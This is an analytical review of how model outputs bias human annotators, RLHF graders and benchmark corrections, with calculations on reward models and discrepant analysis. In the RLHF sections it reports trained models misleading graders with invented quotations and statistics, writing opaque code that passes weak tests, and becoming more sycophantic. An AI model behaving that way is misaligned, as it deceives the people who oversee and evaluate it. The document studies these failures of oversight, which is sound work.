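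Berzak and colleagues also repeated the agreement test on newspaper text from the same collection. Their students agreed on 94.8% of tags when tagging from scratch, and on 95.7% after a separate reviewer had checked each version. Experience and review produced most of the gain in agreement that the Penn Treebank's annotators had got from the tagging program, without making the labels depend on that program.

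More recent studies also had encouraging results. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) compared fully manual annotation of sentence structure with correction of a highly accurate parser's output. Correction was faster and more consistent, and they found no loss of quality. In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, two annotators marked identifying details in pathology reports under three procedures. Pre-filled labels sped up the work and made little difference to quality, though the researchers warn that labels from a different program might have lowered it.

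Suggestions can help most with things that people overlook. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) asked annotators to label what a sentence reveals about its speaker, and showed them the model's labels only after they had recorded their own. The labels the annotators gave were nearly always right, but they often missed about half of the cases. For example, the model marked the speaker of "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a vegetarian, but one annotator did not. The examples were chosen because people and the model had disagreed on them, so people would miss fewer cases in ordinary data.

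*Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful recent claim that a language model's draft did not systematically anchor the clinicians who saw it. Two pathologists turned 893 pathology reports into structured records by correcting the model's draft, and they also annotated 196 of the reports without it. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was only 0.015 higher on average with the draft, and it did not change in 72 of 93 comparisons.

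However, agreement between two raters is an insensitive test of whether they follow a model. Suppose each pathologist independently adopts the draft's answer with probability 0.3, and otherwise agrees with the draft as often as with the other pathologist. Adoption makes the pathologists agree more often only on the 9% of items where both adopt the draft's answer. It would therefore remove 30% of each pathologist's disagreements with the draft, but only 9% of their disagreements with each other.

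The reported change is about that size. With the draft, kappa was 0.844, or 0.156 short of perfect agreement. If kappa had been 0.015 lower without the draft, it would have been 0.171 short, and the draft would have closed about 9% of that gap. The test could therefore easily have missed an adoption rate of 0.3. This calculation doesn't estimate how often the pathologists actually adopted the draft, because the two published averages cover different sets of fields, and the true rate may have been close to zero. A more direct test would score the model against both sets of labels for the 196 reports.

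### Where the effects are largest

The experiments measured different things, so their results are hard to put on one scale. The adoption rates below come from the formula for λ.

| Study | Task | Raters | Design | Effect of seeing the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* | Themes in conversations | 410 crowdworkers | Separate groups with and without suggestions | F1 up from 0.47 to 0.79 (GPT-4) and 0.44 to 0.79 (Llama); adoption rate 0.68–0.78 for the majority vote |
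| Choi and colleagues | Topics in interviews | 4 policy experts | Each expert worked with and without suggestions | Precision up from 44% to 71%; adoption rate 0.49 |
| *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* | Sentence structure | 5 trained students | Annotation from scratch, or correction of either of two parsers | Own-model advantage 3.88 points, shared shift 2.47; adoption rate 0.32–0.39 |
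| Thakur and colleagues | Whether a source supports a sentence | Trained assessors | Different questions with and without verdicts | Agreement up from 56% to 72%; adoption rate 0.36 if questions were equally hard |
| Chow and colleagues | Data from cancer reports | 2 pathologists | With a draft, and a subset without | Kappa between pathologists up by 0.015 |
| Penn Treebank (1993) | Parts of speech | Project annotators | From scratch, or correction of a tagger | Agreement between annotators up from 92.8% to 96.5%; better labels |
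| Mikulová and colleagues | Sentence structure | Annotators | With and without a parser's output | Faster and more consistent, no loss of quality |
| *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* | Identifying details in reports | 2 annotators | Three procedures, one with pre-filled labels | Faster, little difference in quality |
| Beck and colleagues | Emissions figures | 2,784 crowdworkers | No blind group; planted errors | Missed 18% of spelling errors and 69% of errors about the rules |
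| Dhaipule and colleagues | Translation into Hindi | Translators | No blind group | 55% of translations closer to the system they had corrected, 24% to a newer one |

Scores rose most where people working blind disagreed with the model most. In the copying model, the rise is λ(1 − A0), so the same adoption rate raises scores more when there are more disagreements to remove. For example, in part-of-speech tagging, the students adopted 49% of the tags they would otherwise have disputed, the same rate as the policy experts, but they would have disputed fewer than 5% of tags. The programs' scores therefore rose by only about two points, while GPT-4's precision rose by 27. A small rise can mean that the model was already good, so it is weak evidence about whether people were checking its labels.

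Tasks that call for interpretation are the riskiest, because annotators who haven't seen the model's labels often disagree with it on them, and a rater who is unsure of the answer has little reason to overrule a plausible suggestion. The favourable results mostly come from tasks with detailed rules or answers that appear in the text, and often from accurate programs. Majority voting makes the effect larger, and any annotation form that makes disagreeing harder than agreeing probably does too.

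Expertise seems to protect labels less than one might hope, although the evidence is one study of four people and another of assessors who worked on different questions. Neither telling people that a suggestion came from AI nor offering a small bonus for accuracy protected the labels. Hiding the source didn't help either. The students who corrected the parsers' output didn't know where it came from, and their labels were still affected.

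## Graders who are persuaded by the answer, and what training does with their labels

Graders have to read a model's answer to grade it, so researchers can't compare them with a group that hasn't seen it. Instead, researchers use questions with known answers and measure how often graders approve a wrong answer. This false approval rate is the α in the formula for correcting a score.

An answer can raise α in several ways. It may sound confident, or read so smoothly that the grader doesn't look twice. It may quote the one sentence in a document that supports it and leave out the next, which doesn't. A worked solution is perhaps the most effective, because a grader who follows it line by line checks whether each line follows from the one before. This is easier than solving the problem, but it misses a wrong assumption in the first line.

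### The 2024 experiment and its flaws

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In the first task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (about 3,700 words) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five graders, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Few people can read that much in three minutes, so the graders presumably relied on the argument. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

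Wen and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning. For the reading task they did this twice, once with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one fitted to general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated hurried graders, who in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

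| Task and reward | Rise in approvals | Graders' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. An error rate of 58.5% on a yes-or-no decision is worse than chance. The graders hadn't become lazy either, since those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

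Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. When asked about the effects of moving money to open-access journals, it made up quotations with named researchers and dollar figures, and the grader agreed because of the statistics. It also stopped contradicting itself when arguing for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that graders could not follow, so they relied on their own tests, which the code passed. One such program passed every test its grader wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the grader tried.

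Many people have cited this experiment as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) examines the experiment's code and finds serious problems with that reading. The training program cut each story to 482 tokens, and according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story. When a model can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't depend on finding it, it can improve little besides its arguments.

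Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories, used Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the stories short again, the model learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, rerun the task-specific version, or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

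Wen's team replied that they left the information out deliberately, because real graders can't check long documents either. That is a fair description of graders, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lose access to the document. The team's own control supports the same conclusion as the rerun. When they rewarded true correctness, accuracy improved and the model's remaining errors fooled people far less often.

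The measurements of the graders are still valid, because real people did approve those wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence that α depends on the model being graded, but it doesn't reliably show how much a normal training run raises α. *Machine Bullshit (2025)* found a compatible result in a different setting. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, and misleading language became more common, including a 9.8% rise in weasel words on political questions. The study counted misleading phrases but did not measure how many people they misled.

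If α changes during training, correcting scores for grader error with the old value gives the wrong accuracy. Suppose a model writes correct programs 35% of the time both before and after training, and graders always approve 70% of the correct ones. The share of wrong programs they approve, α, rises from 30% to 48%, about as much as in the table. They then approve about 56% of all programs, up from 44%. A developer who still uses the α measured before training will calculate an accuracy of (0.557 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3), or 64%, and conclude that accuracy has nearly doubled. To avoid this error, the developer would have to measure α again after each round of training.

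### Explanations, planted errors and length

Newer experiments vary the explanation shown with an answer while keeping the answer the same. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited people who had finished high school and showed them answers by DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew the basics but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer written afterwards, and arguments both for and against the answer.

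The published accuracy and recall figures allow a calculation of how often each group approved right and wrong answers:

| What graders saw with the answer | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
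| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures only partly support this. The full reasoning raised approval of right answers by 15 points and approval of wrong ones by two, so it evidently carried some information about correctness. The one-sided argument raised false approvals by five points, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. Even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments might be chance.

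The first row is more worrying, because people who saw only the answer did little better than guessing. They had almost no independent judgement to weigh against an explanation. Many graders of advanced work are probably in the same position.

People also miss errors when nobody is defending the answer. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge? (2025)* used pairs of long answers, similar in style, and planted one to three false numbers, names or dates in one answer of each pair. Excluding ties, human annotators preferred the answer with the planted errors 23% of the time.

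Graders can choose an answer because it is longer. *JudgmentBench (2026)* had annotators compare outputs of known quality levels on legal tasks. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the weaker output to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate, under an assumption about how length acts, that about 66% of the better output's advantage above chance was associated with length. If the better output won 80% of the time, for example, length would account for about 20 of the 30 points above chance. Some of this may be sound judgement, since a good legal answer deals with exceptions and so tends to be long. A reward model fitted to these choices would still learn to score longer answers higher.

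### Graders who get help from another model

If graders can't check an answer on their own, a second model could help by criticising it or looking up its claims. But the second model then influences the label too. This contaminates any evaluation of the second model that uses these labels, and it favours the answering model wherever the two models make the same mistakes.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025, Google DeepMind) is the most informative study of AI help for raters. Raters decided whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, and the researchers compared their decisions with labels from high-quality raters. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But people were more accurate on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. The researchers concentrated on those 280 sentences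 and gave nine groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output.

Showing raters search results with quoted evidence but no conclusion worked best. Where the fact-checker was right, this raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be chance. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict reached 86% where it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. By the formula for the adoption rate, they adopted about half of the correct verdicts they would otherwise have missed (14.7 of 28.7 points). The evidence alone had about half that effect.

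Two other results complicate the advice to show raters evidence. Raters who saw two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts did no better or worse than unaided raters, whereas participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment seemed to benefit from hearing both sides. The benefit of evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time on the full set without help. On the difficult sentences, evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the fullest form of help, which included reasoning, verdict and confidence, reduced it.

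In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers instead of one, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. People mostly became better at adopting good suggestions rather than at catching bad ones. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's preferred answer was right, and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong.

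Xu and colleagues also had the model split questions into smaller ones and asked people only about those it was unsure of. A model that chooses what people check can influence their verdict without giving its own. The method gained 25 points on questions about long passages and 10 on factual searches. It gained nothing on three sets of questions about detecting deception, apparently because the smaller questions were about a conversation's topic, not whether anyone in it was being deceptive.

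AI assistance can still produce better labels overall. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments (2026)*, reviewers checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements. Unaided reviewers were less accurate than the AI assistant on every requirement. Reviewers who saw its recommendations accepted some mistakes that unaided reviewers had avoided, but they caught most of its mistakes and gained more accuracy from its good advice than they lost from its bad advice. The algebra predicts a net gain whenever the assistant is more accurate than the people it assists and they copy its correct and incorrect verdicts at similar rates.

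Model-written critiques have a similarly mixed record. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier study of CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)*, Google DeepMind warns that raters given an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which would remove the benefit of having human raters.

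Whether help improves labels depends on how often the helper is right on the items raters see, and on whether it gives them evidence or a verdict. The largest gains with the fewest copied errors came from giving evidence to inexperienced raters.

### How the reward model learns the influence

The usual formula for fitting a reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between the two replies' rewards. We can add a term for whatever steered the rater:

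P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rA − rB + zδ)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards the replies deserve, and δ is the strength of the steering. The variable z is 1 if the rater was steered towards A, −1 if towards B, and 0 if neither. If the replies are equally good and δ is 0.85, a rater steered towards A chooses it 70% of the time. If A is half a point worse, the same rater still chooses it 59% of the time, and B has to be 0.85 points better to be chosen half the time.

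The reward model is given the prompt and the two replies, but not z. Suppose a confident tone steers raters, so that z always points to the more confident reply. A reward model can then fit the choices perfectly by giving confident replies an extra 0.85 points. Raters who value confidence that much would produce the same labels as raters whom confidence misled, so collecting more labels or testing on held-out pairs from the same raters can't distinguish the two.

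Now suppose the steering comes from the screen, which highlights one of the two replies at random. If the replies are tied, the highlight steers half of the raters toward each one, and the tie stays at 50%. If A's true lead is one point, A wins 86% of the time when it is highlighted and 54% when B is. The average is 70%, compared with 73% without steering, so the reward model learns a lead of 0.85 points instead of 1. Random steering therefore keeps the replies in the right order but shrinks the differences between them. A true lead of two points becomes about 1.75.

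Most real cases probably lie between these two. If the highlight shows an automated judge's verdict, and the judge picks the longer reply in 80% of pairs, graders pick the longer of two equally good replies 62% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the longer one about half a point higher.

Randomly choosing which raters are exposed to an influence doesn't prevent bias if the influence always favours the same kind of reply. For instance, an employer might assign tiring shifts at random, but if tired raters favour short replies, training will still reward brevity. The influence averages out only when whether it raises or lowers a reply's rating is unrelated to the reply's text.

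To test label errors that have no consistent direction, Wu trained two reward models on human preference data and randomly swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a growing share of pairs. Halving the typical reward difference between preferred and rejected replies took 16% swapped labels in the smaller model and 33% in the larger. Accuracy on held-back pairs was much less sensitive, falling by less than one point when 10% of labels were swapped.

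When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward differences, the signal was nearly destroyed, but swapping the 30% with the largest left most of it intact. Steering also affects close pairs most. With δ at 0.85, it shifts the probability of a choice by 20 percentage points in a tie, but by no more than six when the gap is three points. The comparison isn't exact, because Wu reversed every label in the targeted group and steering changes only some. Still, a modest share of choices altered by steering could do more damage than the same share of random mistakes.

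### How training strengthens the influence

The usual training method balances reward against a penalty for changing the model. In its idealised version, training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(βg), where g is how much more reward the first reply gets and β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

Suppose a model sounds confident in 20% of its replies, its confident and cautious replies are equally good, and the reward model has learned to score confident replies higher by δ = 0.85. Training raises the share of confident replies to 37% at β = 1, 58% at β = 2, and 95% at β = 5. Training can therefore push the share above 70%, even though the raters preferred confidence by only 70 to 30.

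Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed. The reward gap depends only on comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. The relevant quantity is the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, averaged over these pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices, the reward model gives agreeing replies more reward on average exactly when this quantity is positive, and mild training then increases sycophancy.

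A reward model can learn to favour correction even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the falsehood is glaring. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it is about −0.09, so the reward model would favour correction. A few cases that raters judge very firmly can outweigh many in which they are mildly misled, which is a reason for developers to include items whose errors are easy to verify.

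Shapira and colleagues then looked for such gaps in public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidate replies grew, the sycophantic share of the kept replies rose on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average reward and fell on the others. The reward gap had been measured on a different model's replies, so it predicted the direction of the change for replies that weren't used to calculate it.

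This experiment tests how reward affects behaviour. It doesn't show that misled raters caused the gaps in these reward models. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person may share the mistake.

Developers often train in rounds, collecting new labels on the latest model's replies and training again. If δ stays the same and each round starts from the previous model, each round multiplies the odds of a confident reply by the same factor. In the example with β = 1, the share of confident replies goes from 20% to 37%, then 58%, then 76%. Three rounds have the same effect as one round at β = 3. The experiment by Shapira and colleagues varied how hard they selected for reward within a single round and collected no new labels. It is therefore indirect evidence about repeated rounds, and only if δ stays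 the same.

The steering could also get stronger, because a model that has learned to argue well gives the next round's raters more persuasive replies to judge. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the log-odds of graders approving a wrong answer rose by about 1.0 in both versions of the reading task and 0.8 in programming. These increases are about the size of the δ in the example, although approving a single answer is different from choosing between two. They come from one round of training, and mostly from the setup that Chandna and colleagues criticised, so we can't use them to estimate how fast δ would grow in practice.

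Other effects work against this growth. Once nearly all of a model's replies sound confident, most pairs contain two confident replies, and the steering cancels out. Raters may also become wary. If the truth is easy enough to learn, as it was when Chandna and colleagues restored the stories, accuracy can bring more reward than persuasion. Which effect is stronger may well depend on whether raters can check the answers or have only the reply to go on.

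### A proposed audit of raters' working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same reasoning to strain on raters, an influence that doesn't come from the replies. They propose that raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading about violence or self-harm, come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. These raters don't see a model's verdict, so their labels would not be contaminated in the sense used here. But strain that always favours the same style of reply would enter the reward in the same way as δ.

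In their calculation, if 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, an even split becomes 53 to 47 in its favor. The reward model then scores comforting replies about 0.12 points higher. Hiring more raters does not remove this shift. Separately, raters who share working conditions provide less information than independent raters. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters.

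All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no measurements of raters, labels or models. They cite evidence of psychological strain mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence from people who compare chatbot replies.

They do say what would count for and against the idea. Their most direct prediction is that the more distressing content raters have read, the more they prefer validating replies. Only companies with records of individual raters could test this. Outsiders could test whether a model's replies are unusually validating on prompts about grief or loneliness but not on neutral ones. The proposed audit uses 200 prompts in four categories, with at least five replies per prompt. It measures features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings and the ratio of validating sentences to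 sentences that offer coping strategies, resources or solutions.

A planned pilot would apply these measures to three successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. It could show whether the measures are reliable and whether replies change between stages, but not whether strained raters caused any change, especially since GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for Tulu 3's newly generated comparisons. If the comforting style does become stronger at the stage that uses those ratings, the immediate source will be GPT-4o's preferences, and any human raters will have influenced it only indirectly.

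## Benchmarks corrected only where models disagree with the answer key

As models improve, more of their apparent errors on a benchmark turn out to be mistakes in the answer key. Re-checking a whole benchmark takes a lot of work, so developers usually re-check only the items where a model disagrees with the key. This finds many mistakes quickly, but it misses items where the model and the key give the same wrong answer, and the model keeps the credit for them.

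Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis. They re-test only the specimens on which the test being evaluated disagrees with the reference standard, correct the reference results, and recompute the test's accuracy. Statisticians have argued since the 1990s about whether the new figure is better or worse than the original.

### The chlamydia tests

The argument began with tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. The usual reference standard was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a patient's specimen. New tests that copied the bacterium's DNA many times could detect infections that culture missed, but a comparison with culture counted those detections as false positives. Researchers therefore re-tested specimens that were positive on the new test but negative in culture. If another test confirmed the infection, they reclassified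 the patient as infected.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are infected. Culture detects 70 of them and never gives a false positive. The new test detects 90 and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 healthy patients, and the two tests' errors are unrelated. Then 36 patients test positive on the new test but negative by culture, and a perfect re-test confirms that 27 of them are infected.

| | Sensitivity of the new test | Specificity of the new test |
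|---|---|---|
| True value | 90% | 99% |
| Compared with culture | 90% | 96.1% |
| After re-testing | 92.8% | 99.0% |

Re-testing almost fully corrects the specificity estimate, but it makes the sensitivity estimate too high, because three infected patients were negative on both tests and still count as healthy.

Hadgu (1996) objected to the method in a *Lancet* paper, *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*. The central problem is that the new test's own result helps decide which specimens are re-tested. Re-testing can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so it cannot lower the new test's measured agreement. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, calculated that the bias usually makes a test look better than it is.

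Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that comparing a good test with a poor reference standard also gives biased estimates. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, modelled both biases under conditions typical of chlamydia testing. They concluded that discrepant analysis left only a small bias in specificity, generally smaller than the bias from using culture alone. The sensitivity estimates were less reliable because they depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly less.

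In the example, if culture also gives false positives for 9 of the 900 healthy patients and the new test correctly calls them negative, those 9 patients count as infections that the new test missed. This form of discrepant analysis re-tests only specimens that were positive on the new test, so it never corrects these errors. The new test's estimated sensitivity after re-testing is then 84.9% instead of 92.8%, although the test is the same and culture's specificity is only one percentage point lower.

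Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, came down between the two camps. They agree with the critics that re-testing only disagreements always raises the estimates. But the original estimates can be too high or too low, so either set may be closer to the truth, and nobody can say which without knowing how the reference standard's errors are distributed. (Two of the three worked for Becton Dickinson, a company that makes diagnostic tests.)

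The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such tests, convened four of its advisory panels in February 1998 to discuss the matter. The FDA largely sided with the critics in its 2003 draft guidance. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* told companies not to present a table revised by discrepant analysis, or any sensitivity and specificity calculated from one, even if the re-test is perfect. A perfect re-test of the disagreements can show whether the new test or the old one is right more often, but not how accurate either is. If the re-test is imperfect, the FDA considers its results uninformative about the new test's performance.

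### Recomputing the score or leaving it alone

Researchers still handle re-tests differently. *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* (2010) recomputed its figures, which raised the specificity of the researchers' in-house DNA test from 88.6% to 93.6% and the share of its positive results that were correct from 71.0% to 84.3%.

*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (Esteban, Salar-Vidal and colleagues, 2023) compared a rapid test for joint infections with standard laboratory methods, mostly culture, in 1,544 patients. Re-testing supported the rapid test in 76 of its 79 apparent false positives, but in only 2 of its 20 apparent misses. The paper reports these findings but leaves the test's official sensitivity and specificity unchanged, even though recomputing them would have made the test look better. Readers can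 see that culture probably missed many infections, and they still have the figures calculated before anyone chose which results to re-test.

*Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (Farnsworth, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports results before and after an investigation of 62 disagreements between the panel and the comparison methods. The panel tests spinal fluid for 16 microbes. It initially detected 222 of the 260 infections that the comparison methods found, a positive agreement of 85.4%. After the investigation, positive agreement was 95.3%. Most of the rise came from about 27 apparent misses that the investigators reclassified as correct negatives.

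That may be right, since the comparison methods also give false positives. But a re-test that misses a faint infection would have the same effect as one that correctly finds nothing. The investigation also didn't cover the roughly 25,900 results on which the methods agreed, nearly all of them negative. If both methods had missed one infection in every thousand shared negatives, there would be about 26 more infections, and the panel's sensitivity would be about 86%.

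### The arithmetic for an answer key

Benchmark repairs usually re-check disagreements between the model and the answer key, whichever answer the model gave. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Its key is right on 90% of them and a model is right on 80%. The table gives the counts both if the model's errors are unrelated to the key's and if the model shares 60 of the key's 100 errors.

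| | Unrelated errors | 60 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, key right | 720 | 760 |
| Model right, key wrong | 80 | 40 |
| Model wrong, key right | 180 | 140 |
| Model wrong, key wrong | 20 | 60 |
| Score before re-checking | 74% | 82% |
| Score after perfect re-checking of disagreements | 82% | 86% |
| Accuracy of the repaired key | 98% | 94% |

When the model's errors are unrelated to the key's, the two disagree on 260 questions. A perfect re-check of those questions corrects the key on 80 of them and raises the model's score from 74% to 82%. The true figure is 80%, so the score goes from six points too low to two points too high. The remaining error comes from the 20 mistakes that the model and the key share, which the re-check did not cover. The correction makes the score more accurate, as defenders of discrepant analysis would expect.

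With 60 shared errors, the same perfect re-check makes the score less accurate, even though it improves the key from 90% to 94% correct. The original score of 82% was only two points too high, because the model gained undeserved credit on the 60 shared errors but lost deserved credit on the 40 questions where it was right and the key was wrong. Re-checking restores the lost credit but leaves the shared errors in place, so the score rises to 86%, which is six points too high.

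If the key has k errors and the model shares s of them, the original score is off by 2s − k questions and the repaired score is off by s. The repaired score is closer to the truth only if the model shares fewer than a third of the key's errors. If it shares all of them, the two scores are equally wrong. The developer can't determine s from the results of the repair, because nobody re-checked the questions where the model and the key share an error.

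The calculation so far assumes that the re-checkers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they see the model's answer and wrongly accept it in 30% of the cases where the model is wrong and the key was right. If the model's errors are unrelated to the key's, this replaces 54 correct answers in the key with wrong ones. The model's score rises to 87.4%, more than seven points above its true accuracy, although the key is still more accurate than before, at 92.6%. If the model and the key shared 60 errors, the score would be 90.2% and the key would be slightly less accurate than before the corrections.

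Correcting the key only where one model disagrees with it also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a second model is right on 80% of questions, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first model and the key. Both models originally scored 74%. After a perfect re-check of only the first model's disagreements, the first scores 82% and the second 78.8%. If the re-checkers accept 30% of the first model's errors, the scores are 87.4% and 75.6%, a gap of nearly 12 points even though neither model has changed.

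The lead disappears if the re-checkers are accurate and look at every question on which either model disagrees with the key. Only four of the key's errors would then go undetected, and both models would score 80.4%. This approach takes 420 re-checks instead of 260, and it relies on the two models making different mistakes.

### How developers have repaired benchmarks

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used this wider rule in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They wanted to know whether leading models were fully reliable on easy tasks. Existing benchmarks couldn't show this because nobody knew whether the last few errors came from the models or the answer key. They sampled questions from 15 older benchmarks, gave each question to several models, and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They call the revised benchmarks "platinum" benchmarks.

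One arithmetic question, for instance, stated that someone had 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were. The answer key listed 2. Vendrow and colleagues corrected the key for 26 of the 3,062 questions in the 14 text-only benchmarks and deleted another 310 as ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise defective. They also deleted 352 of the 600 questions in a benchmark about photographs.

Vendrow and colleagues state that their error counts are only a lower bound, because the method misses any bad question on which all the models agree with the key. For example, an ambiguous question stays in the benchmark if every model reads it the way its writer did. Their main finding was that on most of the benchmarks, no model available in January 2025 answered every remaining question correctly. This still holds, since hidden shared errors could only have made the models look more reliable.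 A perfect score would be harder to interpret, because it would mean that a model had matched the key everywhere, including on any wrong answers still in it.

Hidden errors could also penalise later models. If every model in the original group shared a mistake with the key, a better model that gets the question right will lose a point. This problem grows as developers keep reusing a repaired benchmark without re-checking it, because the newest models are the most likely to be right where the older models were wrong.

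In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) corrected a benchmark in which models choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, such as whether "study" means an investigation or the report about it. They had eight versions of GPT-5.5 answer all 4,917 items and flagged an item if at least six disagreed with the existing label. Three professional lexicographers independently reviewed the 363 flagged items. If two agreed on a sense, it became the label. The researchers changed 211 labels, kept 96 and removed the other 56 items.

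The reviewers did not know which sense was the original label or which one a model preferred, so they evidently didn't just approve the model's objections. However, the screen highlighted senses that an earlier annotation or the automated systems had marked as plausible, and Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored the reviewers.

The larger gap is that the reviewers never saw the other 4,554 items. These kept their old labels, including about 500 where at least one version of GPT-5.5 had given a different answer. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that because a label could change only where GPT-5.5 disagreed with it, the corrections give language models a "structural tailwind". They found that GPT-5.5 did not lead other models on the contested items. This suggests the corrections did not favour GPT-5.5 over its rivals, but language models in general may still have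 gained over older, specialised systems.

The best model scores 95.6% on the repaired benchmark, and the three leading families are statistically indistinguishable. A 1% error rate among the unreviewed labels would mean about 46 wrong labels, or nearly one percentage point, which is enough to reorder models that are fractions of a point apart.

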